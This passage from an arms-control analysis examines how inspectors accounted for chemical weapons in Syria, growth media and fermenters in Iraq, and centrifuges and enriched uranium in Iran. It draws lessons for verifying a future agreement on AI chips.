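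The new authorities gave the OPCW much wider access. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of them and judged that at least four might need to be declared. Samples from deteriorated barrels buried underground contained two chemical warfare agents. The authorities also handed over 37 boxes of documents. But 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location near Aleppo that had already been reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

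In May 2026, a team visiting undeclared sites in Syria's northern coastal and central areas found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* quotes UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu as calling this the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency report *La Syrie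 démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

Syria had meanwhile regained its voting rights in the OPCW, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported in July. Member states had suspended them in 2021 until Syria completed its declaration. In November 2025 they changed the rule so that progress could be enough, and the declaration was still incomplete in May 2026. That seems a sensible way to treat a government that is helping to find its predecessor's weapons, but it means the restored vote isn't evidence that the inventory is complete.

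Before the government fell, the OPCW could report that it had verified the destruction of 70,493.640 tonnes of the most dangerous class of chemical weapons worldwide, a figure exact to the kilogram and equal to 100 percent of the declared total. That total never included the bombs and rockets found in 2026. The opening inventory for an agreement on AI chips could omit items in the same way, and inspectors would have no chemical traces to help them find the missing chips.

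### Chips and ordinary chemical plants

AI chips resemble the equipment in this system more than the chemicals. A chip can be reused for another task, just as a reactor can make a different product after each batch, whereas thiodiglycol that has been turned into a polymer is permanently removed from the account.

Most of the treaty's equipment rules would be hard to transfer to AI chips, though. They rely on finding machinery with a weapons history or a weapons design, destroying it and leaving the rest of industry alone. A chip used to train a forbidden model has no special part to remove, and once its memory was wiped it would be as capable as any other chip of its type. It would therefore immediately pass the conversion test, which requires that a plant be no easier to misuse than its neighbours, so the test would be meaningless. In the treaty's terms, AI chips are standard equipment in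 ordinary factories, which the Convention does not count.

The Convention requires states to declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals, with a lower threshold for some chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a text of the US rules, explains that the aim is to identify facilities capable of producing agents or precursors. At the end of 2024 there were 4,617 of these plants, compared with 885 declarable facilities for all three schedules. The OPCW inspected 137 of the plants during the year, about 3 percent of those open to inspection. At three more sites, inspectors found on arrival that the plant was on their list because of a declaration error.

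The AI equivalent would be a register of data centres above a certain size, with occasional visits. It would cost much less than tracking every chip, and it could show inspectors where the capacity was. But if visits came about once every thirty years, the current average for these chemical plants, they would be almost useless for checking machines that can switch to a different job in an afternoon. A register of individual chips would go well beyond anything the Convention attempts for reactors. It might still be feasible, because chipmaking is so concentrated, whereas many workshops can build a steel vessel with a stirrer.

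## Growth media and fermenters in Iraq, 1991 to 2005

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq kept accounts of both growth medium and equipment, including fermenters. Growth medium is a nutrient powder that bacteria feed on, so every batch of anthrax uses some up. Fermenters are the stirred tanks in which the bacteria multiply, and they can be reused after cleaning. Iraq had lawful reasons to own both, since hospitals buy the powder, and vaccine plants and breweries need the tanks.

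The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that it did. For four years Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme and admitted only to basic research by ten people.

### Enough growth medium for 195 years

In UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated 10 April, the inspectors reported that an Iraqi state purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said the powder was for diagnostic tests in hospitals and that the size of the order was a mistake. But by Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year:

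39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years of hospital use

The manufacturer guaranteed the powder for four or five years, so the hospitals could have used about a tonne of it in that time. Diagnostic laboratories buy medium in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once open, but these deliveries came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The kinds ordered were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, and did not include those that hospitals use most.

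UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of growth media still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. This account implied that none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had sent the looted hospitals replacements, although tonnes of the same powder were in storage. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

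This calculation was much cruder than the plutonium balance, but it was precise enough. UNSCOM had import figures that it could check with foreign suppliers, a stored quantity that it could inspect, and a civilian explanation that was wrong by a factor of nearly 200, far more than any plausible measurement error could account for. The method was the same as comparing an ink maker's orders with the thiodiglycol in its warehouse.

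According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to draw up a balance of both equipment and growth medium. The attempt strengthened its suspicion of Al Hakam, which Iraq presented as an animal feed factory.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents in quantity. UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, attributes the admission in *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) to pressure from the inspectors, whose evidence included information from suppliers about equipment and growth medium. Iraq also had a political motive. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) reports that the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to deal with the biological question if Iraq saw a prospect of sanctions ending.

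The evidence from growth medium did not lead Iraq to disclose everything. In July 1995 the government still denied having put any agent into weapons. It changed its account on 17 August, ten days after General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

### Why the account stayed open

Once Iraq had admitted production, UNSCOM could in principle have completed the balance by checking that imports minus the medium used and lost equaled the medium left. Its attempt is in a report circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). The first four columns of figures are Iraq's, in kilograms. The last is UNSCOM's estimate of the minimum amount still missing.

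| Medium | Imported | Used for agent | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 | Missing, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |

Iraq's figures balance to within a kilogram, which is suspiciously close for a secret programme that claimed to have destroyed its records. Iraq acknowledged that it had worked out the "used" column backwards from estimates of how much agent it had made. UNSCOM thought Iraq had chosen the figure of 705 kg for lost peptone to bring the balance to zero. Iraq said thieves had taken most of the peptone from a school where staff had moved supplies during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any growth medium.

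UNSCOM called the imports of growth media the only fixed point in the equation, but Iraq had understated even those by at least 600 kg. The amount destroyed was also uncertain, because many containers were already open and some had the wrong labels when UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the remaining medium in 1996. Its estimate of the peptone destroyed ranged from 200 to 470 kg. Adding a 100 kg order that Iraq had left out to the 1,500 kg of peptone it declared, then subtracting the 45 kg used and the high estimate of 470 kg destroyed, leaves 1,085 kg, close to UNSCOM's minimum for the amount unaccounted for.

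The four minimums add up to 2,160 kg, about 5 percent of the more than 40 tonnes of medium that Iraq eventually acknowledged importing in 1988. How much a missing kilogram mattered depended on the type of medium. UNSCOM calculated that 520 kg of yeast extract was enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax spores, over three times what Iraq had declared. The missing peptone was enough for about 16 times the declared amount of *Clostridium perfringens*, the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, while the missing casein would have added only 6 percent to the botulinum toxin.

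### Agents that grow back

Bacteria multiply, unlike plutonium, so a weapons programme can start again from a very small sample. In 1991 Iraq gave inspectors about 70 unopened vials of bacteria and other microbes, and said it had already sterilised the working cultures grown from such samples. UNMOVIC found no records to confirm this. An error of one vial would not be detectable in an account kept in litres or tonnes, but it could matter more than a missing drum of agent.

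The production rate at Al Hakam shows how little a count of existing agent could guarantee. The plant had nine large fermenters with a total volume of 14,060 litres. UNSCOM assumed a five-day cycle, or 73 batches a year, and arrived at about 820,000 litres, which implies that the product filled about four-fifths of the tanks:

14,060 litres × 73 batches × 0.8 = about 820,000 litres a year

That is 82,000 litres when concentrated tenfold. Iraq declared that its whole programme had made 8,445 litres of concentrated anthrax. Al Hakam's actual output was much lower than its capacity, but at full capacity, with every tank making anthrax, the plant could have replaced that amount in less than six weeks. Even proof that Iraq had destroyed every litre would therefore have given little lasting assurance while the plant was still standing.

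The growth medium was replaceable as well. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the US-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to develop and make its own. The group had no direct evidence that Iraq used this medium for anthrax after 1991. But with domestic production, foreign suppliers' invoices would no longer have shown how much medium Iraq had, and UNSCOM's calculation depended on that figure.

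Quantity accounting is therefore much more useful for exposing past production of living agents than for limiting future production. UNSCOM used the growth medium mainly to find out what Iraq had already made, and it needed to control the equipment to limit what Iraq could make next.

### What a tag on a fermenter could establish

UNSCOM's rule was to account for every item on its inventory until it was consumed, disposed of, or no longer working. That might take a few years for growth medium, but a stainless-steel tank can last for decades.

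By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites in Iraq. As far as it knew, only five had played a significant part in the weapons programme. The rest included 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Inspectors listed the dual-use equipment at each site, attached numbered tags to it and returned to check it, usually without warning. Iraq had to report transfers and modifications.

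UNSCOM used a similar system for chemical equipment. It tagged 833 items at 20 sites and required Iraq to give 30 days' notice before moving any of them. It rejected some moves because they would have given Iraq a plant that it could use for weapons with hardly any changes. It also caught several moves that Iraq had made without permission.

An intact tag shows an inspector that a machine is the one on the list and that it is still on site, but not what it has been used to make. By Iraq's account, its weapons programme took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Daura, near Baghdad, and used the plant's six vaccine fermenters to make about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin between November 1990 and mid-January 1991. When inspectors first arrived later in 1991, the plant was back with the Ministry of Agriculture and all trace of weapons production had gone. Even if the fermenters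 had been tagged throughout, an inspector checking them before and after the toxin was made would have found vaccine fermenters in a vaccine plant both times.

Tags would have been more useful against Al Hakam. Its nine large fermenters came from a veterinary vaccine company in November 1988, and a smaller production line came from a former protein plant. An inspector checking tags would have noticed that the equipment had moved, and could have asked why a vaccine company was giving up its fermenters. Regular location checks on AI chips would provide the same kind of clue.

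After the war, Al Hakam made animal feed and a bacterial insecticide, and it expanded. By April 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras there. They could show whether anyone was changing how the equipment was used, but they could not record the anthrax production, which had taken place five years before. UNSCOM's suspicions came from other evidence, such as expensive air filters in the animal house that a feed plant didn't need, and a certificate Iraq had falsified to say that a fermenter bought for Al Hakam was going to another site.

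After the admission, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in May and June 1996, including more than 300 pieces of equipment. At Daura it destroyed only the equipment that had made botulinum toxin, about 40 pieces. It identified these pieces largely from Iraq's declarations and the memories of staff, but also from samples. It tagged the remaining equipment, including other fermenters, and left it in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention draws a similar distinction between weapons equipment and ordinary equipment, but at Daura identical tanks could be classified differently because of what a technician remembered.

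Laboratory analysis sometimes revealed past uses of equipment that Iraq had not disclosed. In 1998, tests of missile warhead fragments for UNSCOM found traces of anthrax spores from at least seven warheads, although Iraq had declared only five anthrax warheads.

The monitoring was also expensive, considering that it covered only one country. UNSCOM had more than 200 long-term staff and brought in some 700 visiting experts a year. Its budget was about $35 million a year, not counting the spy planes and other help that governments provided free. Governments lent it chemical inspectors for three months at a time, and the average inspector needed two of those months to learn the job.

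### Resolution 1051 and equipment from abroad

Inspectors tagged equipment already in Iraq. In March 1996, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051 (1996)* approved a system for new arrivals. Under the design UNSCOM had described the year before, Iraq and the exporting government would each notify a joint office of UNSCOM and the IAEA about any supply of listed dual-use items. Inspectors would compare the two notifications and examine the goods and their papers on arrival. They would then tag equipment where appropriate and add it to the file for its destination site. They could also make unannounced visits to border crossings to look for unreported goods.

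The designers planned for the period after sanctions, when Iraq could freely buy such goods again, and expected no more than 2,000 shipments a year. That is few enough to track individually, as states now do with Schedule 1 chemicals. UNSCOM reported in 1999 that the arrangements were working satisfactorily for chemical items.

Equipment made inside Iraq was harder to track. Iraq acknowledged that one of its engineering works had built 39 mobile tanks for the biological programme, which workers could have converted into fermenters. An Iraqi report from 1990 put the number at 70. Even if the total was 39, UNSCOM could not account for more than 20 tanks.

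The missile account shows the same difference between imports and local products. Iraq had bought 819 long-range missiles from a single foreign supplier, which gave UNSCOM the serial numbers of engines and other parts. UNSCOM combined these with Iraqi firing records and excavated engine remains to account for 817 of the missiles. An Iraqi inventory also listed seven missiles that Iraq had made itself and claimed to have destroyed, but inspectors never found their remains. Serial numbers from an independent manufacturer can evidently survive war, secret destruction and burial, which favours starting the register of AI chips at the factory.

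### What the missing material turned out to be

No inspectors worked in Iraq from the end of 1998 until November 2002, when UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, began work. It started from UNSCOM's list of open balances. Governments were less careful with the list. The British government cited the discrepancy in growth medium in its September 2002 dossier on Iraq, and in October the CIA stated without qualification, in *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

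After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found no such stockpile. David Kay, the group's first leader, told the US Senate that large stockpiles of deployed chemical and biological weapons were unlikely to have existed (UNMOVIC 2004). The gaps in Iraq's accounts, which governments had taken as signs of hidden weapons, were largely the result of Iraq destroying weapons without keeping records. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and agent in the summer of 1991, in breach of the Security Council's demand for supervision, and later could not say exactly when the order was given. UNMOVIC found remains at the sites Iraq named, which supported its claim to have destroyed some weapons there but did not establish how many.

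A former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had used about 550 kg of the peptone growth medium it had declared lost to make undeclared anthrax between 1989 and early 1991. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with UNSCOM's disbelief in the reported theft from the school. The Survey Group thought there was only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of that anthrax until 2003, though it found no proof that Iraq had destroyed it all.

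UNSCOM was right that Iraq's figures were false, but this did not show that the missing material still existed. In 1999 UNSCOM said it didn't know whether Iraq had kept the growth medium or used it. A gap in the accounts can mean a hidden stock, unrecorded destruction, undeclared past production or an incorrect opening figure. Iraq could not close the gap by telling the truth in 2002, because the evidence it needed was lost in 1991. An owner who scraps AI chips without a witness could end up in the same position, which is a good reason for an agreement to require a witness.

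### Tagged equipment after the inspectors left

UNMOVIC withdrew its inspectors just before the invasion and could not send them back, so it had to track the equipment using satellite photographs. These can show that a building is gone but not where its contents went. *90 Iraqi dual-use sites looted or razed* (UN News, 2005) reported that by March 2005 about 90 of 353 sites with dual-use equipment or materials had been looted or razed. By June, material had disappeared from 109 sites, according to *U.N.: Weapons Equipment Missing in Iraq* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2005).

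UNMOVIC (2005) knew of about 7,900 dual-use items that had been at those 109 sites:

- 4,780 chemical items
- 3,000 missile-related items
- 130 biological items

Only 12 of the sites were biological, and UNMOVIC concluded that these had suffered less damage than the others. The figures cover what the sites had once held. Looters may not have taken all 7,900 items, but UNMOVIC no longer knew what had happened to them.

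Some of the equipment had left the country as scrap. According to the Arms Control Association, photographs that IAEA investigators took in a Rotterdam scrapyard helped UNMOVIC trace missing material. By September 2004 UNMOVIC had reported finding at least 42 missile engines. Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told RFE/RL (2004) that the commission had tagged thousands of items, including fermenters, but had only a "snapshot" from its last visits.

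The Iraq Survey Group searched for some of the tagged equipment. Its *Summary of Known UN-Tagged Equipment* lists a 20-litre shaking incubator, a device that keeps cultures warm and in motion, as "Not Found". The entry records the incubator's tag number, building and room, and gives its past, present and future use as research on breaking down hydrocarbons.

Although the machines were lost, UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) credits the monitoring with keeping Iraq from reviving its programmes while inspectors were present. That protection ended with the inspections, but much of the equipment was built to last longer. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007, and its inspectors never returned to check the tags on the equipment.

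## Iran's centrifuges, 2015 to 2026

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited both the number of gas centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) and the stock of enriched uranium they produced. In Iraq, UN inspectors could tag fermenters, but no agreement limited how many Iraq could own. China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK and the US negotiated the JCPOA with Iran, and the IAEA checked that Iran kept to it. The deal is the closest precedent for an account of AI chips because inspectors had to keep count of both a durable machine and the material it processes. They later lost count of both the centrifuges and the uranium, several years apart.

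### Separative work

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, the fuel of most power reactors contains about 5 percent, and weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. Engineers measure the effort of separating the isotopes in separative work units (SWU). The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that this effort depends only on the amount of product and the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste, whatever the technology. Producing a kilogram from natural uranium takes about 7.3 SWU at 5 percent enrichment and 202 SWU at 93 percent.

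The physicist Rob Goldston defines total separative work as the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and by their "separative power", a rate in separative work units (SWU) per year. For AI chips, the nearest counterpart would be the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour.

Enrichment rates differ a lot between centrifuge models. In *Beyond the IR-1*, Voûte and Lincy (2021) estimate that Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, performs about 0.8 SWU a year in practice, although Iran has claimed 2 to 3. Some experts estimate 3 to 4 SWU a year for the next generation, the IR-2m. A typical modern machine in Europe or the United States performs 50, according to Holdren.

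A limit on the number of centrifuges therefore does little to limit capacity unless it specifies the model. The deal specified the IR-1 and called for an agreed procedure for measuring how well the IR-1 and two newer models performed. Without that procedure, Iran could have gained capacity by improving the IR-1 without adding machines.

### Why the deal limited both machines and uranium

Under the JCPOA's *Annex I*, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years, all at its Natanz plant. For fifteen years, it could not enrich above 3.67 percent or keep more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the compound that centrifuges process) at that level, or the equivalent in another chemical form. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the change as a cut from nearly 20,000 IR-1s to about 6,100. The thousand or so beyond the 5,060 at Natanz stayed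 at Fordow, an underground plant where the deal banned uranium enrichment.

The permitted machines could do less work in a year than it takes to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapon-grade material:

5,060 machines × 0.8 SWU a year = about 4,050 SWU a year

25 kg × 202 SWU per kg = about 5,050 SWU

They would have needed about 15 months. The true figure is slightly higher because the IAEA's 25 kg counts only the uranium-235. Inspectors could enter the plant every day, so other governments would have had a long time to react.

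But the 15 months apply only if Iran starts from natural uranium. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach weapon grade, so a state with a large stock of 5 percent uranium could finish much sooner. The permitted machines could legally have built up such a stock. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that they could make roughly 1,400 to 2,000 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a year, enough to reach the 300 kg limit in less than three months. Before the deal, Iran had accumulated over 16,000 kg, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*.

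A limit on enriched uranium alone would have failed for the opposite reason. With 20,000 IR-1 centrifuges and almost no enriched uranium, Iran could still have done all the enrichment work from the beginning in about four months.

| Time to do the separative work for 25 kg | From natural uranium | From a large stock at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s | about 15 months | about 4 months |
| 20,000 IR-1s | about 4 months | about 1 month |

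These are theoretical minimums that exclude the time needed to prepare the plant. The deal needed both limits to keep Iran in the top left corner of the table.

The permitted stock of 300 kg contained only about 202 kg of uranium. At 3.67 percent enrichment, that included 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so no number of centrifuges could have produced a full significant quantity from it. Iran had to dilute anything above the limit to the level of natural uranium or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium.

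Fuel assemblies from Russia were automatically exempt from the limit, but finished fuel made in Iran was exempt only if a technical group agreed that it could not readily be turned back into hexafluoride. The IAEA applies a similar test before it lets material leave its accounts, and both tests raise the question of how difficult recovery must be.

Iran had little immediate civilian use for the machines it gave up. One large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, and the 5,060 machines could have supplied less than 3 percent of that amount. Russia was already providing the fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr. It would be much harder to persuade a government to accept a similar limit on AI chips that its companies use around the clock.

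### Surplus machines in a locked hall

Iran could keep its surplus centrifuges. It moved about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms into storage at Natanz under IAEA monitoring, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. When a working IR-1 broke, Iran could replace it with one from storage, but only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. If the number of IR-1s in storage fell to 500, Iran could resume making them, but no faster than the average monthly rate of breakdowns and without raising the reserve above 500.

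Accountants can usually calculate how much uranium a reactor has used up, but a centrifuge leaves the account only when somebody declares it broken. A dishonest owner could declare a working centrifuge broken and take it elsewhere, so the 2015 deal required an inspector to confirm each failure. When Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991, no inspector confirmed the destruction as it happened.

Before the deal, David Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security, argued for destroying the surplus centrifuges. He warned, in remarks quoted by The Tower, that Iran could otherwise reinstall them and return to its original capacity. The Chemical Weapons Convention follows the same logic and makes destruction the default for equipment in weapons plants. Albright proved mostly right. By August 2021, Voûte and Lincy report, Iran had 1,044 IR-2ms installed in the main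 plant at Natanz, about as many as it had put into storage, and most were probably the same machines. Iran no longer had the uranium it had sold abroad, however, and had to enrich more to replace it.

The 2015 deal had different rules for newer centrifuges that Iran was still developing. Iran could test a few of them with uranium, but for some it had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium back together at the end, so the tests did not add to its stock of enriched uranium. Inspectors could check this by looking at the pipes. There is no similarly simple way to let AI chips run and then cancel the result, because the owner may already have copied it.

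### Counting rotor tubes and bellows

Counting the centrifuges at Natanz does not reveal whether Iran has others elsewhere. If Iran could secretly make more, it could respect the limit of 5,060 while enriching uranium at a second site. Voûte and Lincy call this a "sneakout" and point out that better centrifuges increase the risk because a secret plant would need fewer of them and less space. They estimate that one IR-2m does the work of four or five IR-1s.

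The deal therefore extended the count to rotor tubes, the parts of a centrifuge that spin, and bellows, the flexible joints between tubes. Paragraph 80 of the annex required Iran to give the IAEA an initial inventory of all these parts, including those already inside centrifuges, and to report every change. Inspectors could count and number them. Iran also had to declare the equipment that makes these parts, wherever it was, and let the IAEA monitor it continuously.

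With this information, inspectors could draw up a balance much like the one for plutonium:

tubes in the first inventory + tubes made − tubes destroyed = tubes in centrifuges + spare tubes

Rotor tubes are separate objects, so the two sides should match exactly. But the balance works only if inspectors know how many tubes Iran has made, and they can learn that only by watching production. In Iraq, UNSCOM could account for nearly all the imported missiles because a foreign supplier had the serial numbers. Iran had bought some 2,000 centrifuge components and some sub-assemblies abroad between 1985 and 2002, but it later learned to make the parts itself, and no outside company could have told the IAEA how many there were. (For AI chips, the equivalent would be to monitor the chip factories.)

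The annex set longer periods for things that come earlier in production. The limit on working centrifuges was to last ten years, and the limit on enriched uranium and the monitoring of stored centrifuges fifteen. Monitoring was to last twenty years for rotor tubes and bellows, and twenty-five for ore concentrate, the powder that mills produce from uranium ore. The longer periods were sensible because a hidden stock of parts or ore could supply a secret plant many years later. The limit of 5,060 working centrifuges would have expired in January 2026 even if everybody had kept to the deal.

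### How the inspectors lost the centrifuge count

Inspectors can rely on an old count only if they know nothing has changed since they made it. They use seals, cameras and repeated visits to maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. As long as the seal on a storeroom is intact and the camera has been running, they don't have to recount the centrifuges inside. After a gap in monitoring they can count again, but they will see only the machines the owner shows them.

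The IAEA monitored the whole deal from January 2016 until May 2019. The United States had withdrawn in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one. In July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had passed the 300 kg limit. Iran had already announced that it would no longer observe the limit, so the inspectors did not have to uncover the breach.

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the rest of the deal, including the extra monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* describes the compromise that followed. Some cameras would keep recording, but the IAEA would receive the recordings only when Iran got sanctions relief under a restored deal. If that had happened soon, inspectors might have been able to watch the recordings from the missing months and update their count.

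The recordings were soon in doubt. The equipment could not run for more than three months without servicing, and in early September 2021 Iran had still not allowed a service due on 24 August. The recordings had a definite gap at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge components, where Iran had removed the four cameras after a reported attack in June. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, two were intact, one was badly damaged, and one was destroyed and its data storage was missing. Iran said the attack had destroyed the camera, and the IAEA asked Iran to look for the storage unit. The balance of parts depended on continuous observation at Karaj and other places, so even a short gap there could affect the whole count.

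In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The parties never restored the deal, and the IAEA concluded that it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made.

Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants under Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, so they could still see the machines there. They had lost track of machines and parts that Iran had made but not installed. An owner of AI chips could create the same blind spot by admitting inspectors to its data centres but not to its warehouses.

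Inspectors could follow a rapid expansion in the plants. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) put installed capacity at roughly 58,800 SWU a year, more than fourteen times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s allowed under the old limit. By June the number of installed machines was only about four times that limit. The rest of the increase came from better models.

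### The strikes of June 2025 and the last estimates

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks ended two days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The last estimates are in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 3 September. Before the attacks, Iran's three operating enrichment plants contained over 20,000 centrifuges. Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times the uranium in the 300 kg of hexafluoride that the deal allowed. Of that stockpile, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the past operation of the plants.

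Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that, by an IAEA yardstick, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. This agrees with the significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235, since the material contains about 265 kg, or ten and a half times that amount.

Goldston calculates that Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into the 60 percent uranium. The 5,060 IR-1s would have needed almost fourteen years to do that much work, and enriching the stock to 90 percent would take only about 1 percent more work. Enriched uranium in effect stores past centrifuge work, so bombing the centrifuges does not undo that work. A trained model's weights store past computing in the same way, although weights, unlike uranium, can be copied.

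According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), the attacks destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges, almost 22,000 by its count. Yet for the first time in over 15 years, the institute did not estimate how quickly Iran could make weapon-grade uranium, because it would have had to guess how much enriched uranium was still available and how many centrifuges Iran had made but not yet deployed. The unknown number of spare centrifuges had been a fairly minor uncertainty while inspectors could see more than 20,000 installed ones, but after the attacks the spares might be the only centrifuges Iran had left.

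### The position in November 2026

In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, and some of the strikes hit nuclear sites.

In June 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, which had stayed open to them after the 2025 attacks. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued the same week, reports that the agency could not state the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium because it had no information about the enrichment plants or access to them. The agency also could not state the number of centrifuges, because it had had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

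The IAEA has had to rely on satellite photographs, as UNMOVIC did in Iraq after 2003. Photographs from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but they did not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security thought in 2025 that Iran had probably not installed any centrifuges there yet. If Iran has installed any since, inspectors would not have counted the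 machines or measured their product.

At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Najafi has a point about June 2025, since inspectors were working in the enrichment plants until the week of the attack. But his argument doesn't cover the centrifuge workshops, which Iran had closed to inspectors more than four years earlier. It has also weakened with time. The four governments' joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), cited the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors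 out of the damaged plants.

### Are machines harder to account for than materials?

In its September 2025 report, the IAEA said that its loss of continuity of knowledge about Iran's uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", but that it would "not be able to restore" its knowledge of the centrifuges, rotors and bellows. This might mean that an account of equipment is more fragile than an account of material, which would be a problem for any plan to count AI chips.

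The same sentence of the report contains evidence against that conclusion, because its list of things the agency can't restore also includes two materials, heavy water and ore concentrate. Some reactors use heavy water to slow neutrons, and ore concentrate is the raw material for all of Iran's enriched uranium.

| | Last IAEA verification | Lost for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium stock | May 2025 | Not according to the IAEA |
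| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 | Yes |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | February 2021 | Yes |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 | Yes |
| Ore concentrate | February 2021 | Yes |

The outcomes match the dates more closely than they match the difference between machines and materials, and the dates depend on the legal basis for the inspections. The IAEA verified enriched uranium under the permanent safeguards agreement, and continued to after Iran abandoned the 2015 deal. The other four accounts depended on the deal's extra monitoring. An agreement on AI chips would have no older treaty to fall back on, so all its accounts would be as vulnerable as the centrifuge count was.

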